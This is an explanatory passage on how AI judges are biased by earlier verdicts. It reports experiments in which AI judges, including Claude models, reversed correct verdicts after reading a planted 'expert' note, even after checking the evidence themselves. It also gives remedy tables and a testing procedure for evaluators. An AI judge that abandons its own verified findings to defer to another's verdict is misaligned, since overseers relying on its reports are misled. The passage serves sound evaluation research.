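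| Reason step by step | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

The warning worked well on the items that the older model had labelled correctly. But when GPT-4.1 scored a single summary, the earlier score lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. With step-by-step reasoning, the drop was 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the AI judge's input where possible. Their labelling test measured only the harm from wrong labels, because every label given to GPT-4.1 was wrong.

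AI judges can be swayed by someone else's verdict even when they can gather their own evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to find out whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge first gave a verdict without any hint, then judged the same work again after reading that a "domain expert" had confidently reached the opposite verdict. Judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after reading this, depending on the model and the type of task.

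In one case, the AI judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, but still marked the work as failed. A panel of AI models classified the harmful reversals. By its count, between 67% and 75% of those made by the two Claude models followed this pattern, in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then gave the expert's verdict instead. A real expert's opinion would be good evidence, but it would hardly outweigh a direct count of the rows.

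The note always contradicted the AI judge's first verdict, so it was correct whenever that verdict had been wrong. The experiment therefore measured the note's benefit as well as its harm. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four remedies. The last column is our calculation of how often the AI judge must be right, when it disagrees with an earlier verdict, for the remedy to improve accuracy.

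| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | AI judge must be right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | – |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 58% of disagreements |
| Citing evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 85% |
| Guidance drawn from the AI judge's past work | 8% | 13% | 63% |
| Second check that each "fail" verdict cites a specific failure | 16% | 29% | 33% |

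The one-line instruction saves 13 of every 100 right verdicts but loses 18 of every 100 corrections. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI judge is right, the two effects balance when 13*p* = 18(1 − *p*), or *p* = 58%. The instruction is worth adding if the AI judge is clearly better than the earlier reviewers, but not if the reviewers are better. The figure for the second check is very rough because it depends on differences of only one and two points. The researchers also knew what kind of note to guard against when they wrote the instruction and the guidance, so both might work less well against an unfamiliar kind.

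Replacing the person with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, but it makes blind grading easier. An AI judge can grade the same item in two separate sessions, with and without the earlier verdict, without carrying anything over from the first to the second, whereas a person can't easily forget an answer they have seen. Even a blind AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it grades, especially if both were trained on similar data.

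### A test that any evaluator can run

Because these remedies work in some settings and fail in others, evaluators should test how their own judges respond to an AI system's answers. They can do this with questions whose correct answers they already know:

1. Collect questions that the system has answered, including many that it got wrong. Use its real mistakes where possible, since deliberate ones may be easier to spot.
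2. For each judge, show the system's answer on a random half of the questions and hide it on the rest. Make sure that some judges see the answer to each question and others don't, so that hard questions don't all fall on one side.
3. Give judges the same time and materials in both conditions.
4. Count a hidden answer as accepted if the judge independently chooses it.
5. Compare the acceptance of right answers and wrong answers separately.

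With the acceptance rates from the earlier invented example, the results would look like this:

| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 40 points | 30 points |

Showing the answers makes these judges accept more right and wrong answers alike. Acceptance rises more for wrong answers, so the judges also become worse at telling the two apart.

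The number of wrong answers matters most. The evaluator needs about 95 verdicts on wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385. These figures assume independent verdicts, so the evaluator will need more if the verdicts all come from a few judges or concern the same few mistakes. If the system is right 95% of the time, an ordinary sample would need about 1,900 verdicts in each condition to provide 95 on wrong answers.

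Making half of the answers wrong would reduce that to 190, but judges who expect the usual accuracy will then trust the system too much during the test, like the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Judges who know that half of the answers are wrong may be more careful than they are at work. The evaluator could instead mix known mistakes into ordinary work over several weeks, keeping errors nearly as rare as usual, and remove those mistakes before anyone uses the results.

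Judges may also guess some of the hidden answers, which would make the effect of seeing them look smaller than it is. The evaluator can check this by asking judges, after each verdict, what they think the system answered. To test a remedy, the evaluator can add a third condition in which judges see the answer and also have to pause, read objections or follow another procedure. The remedy is promising if judges accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The time they spend on each question will show how much the remedy slows them down.
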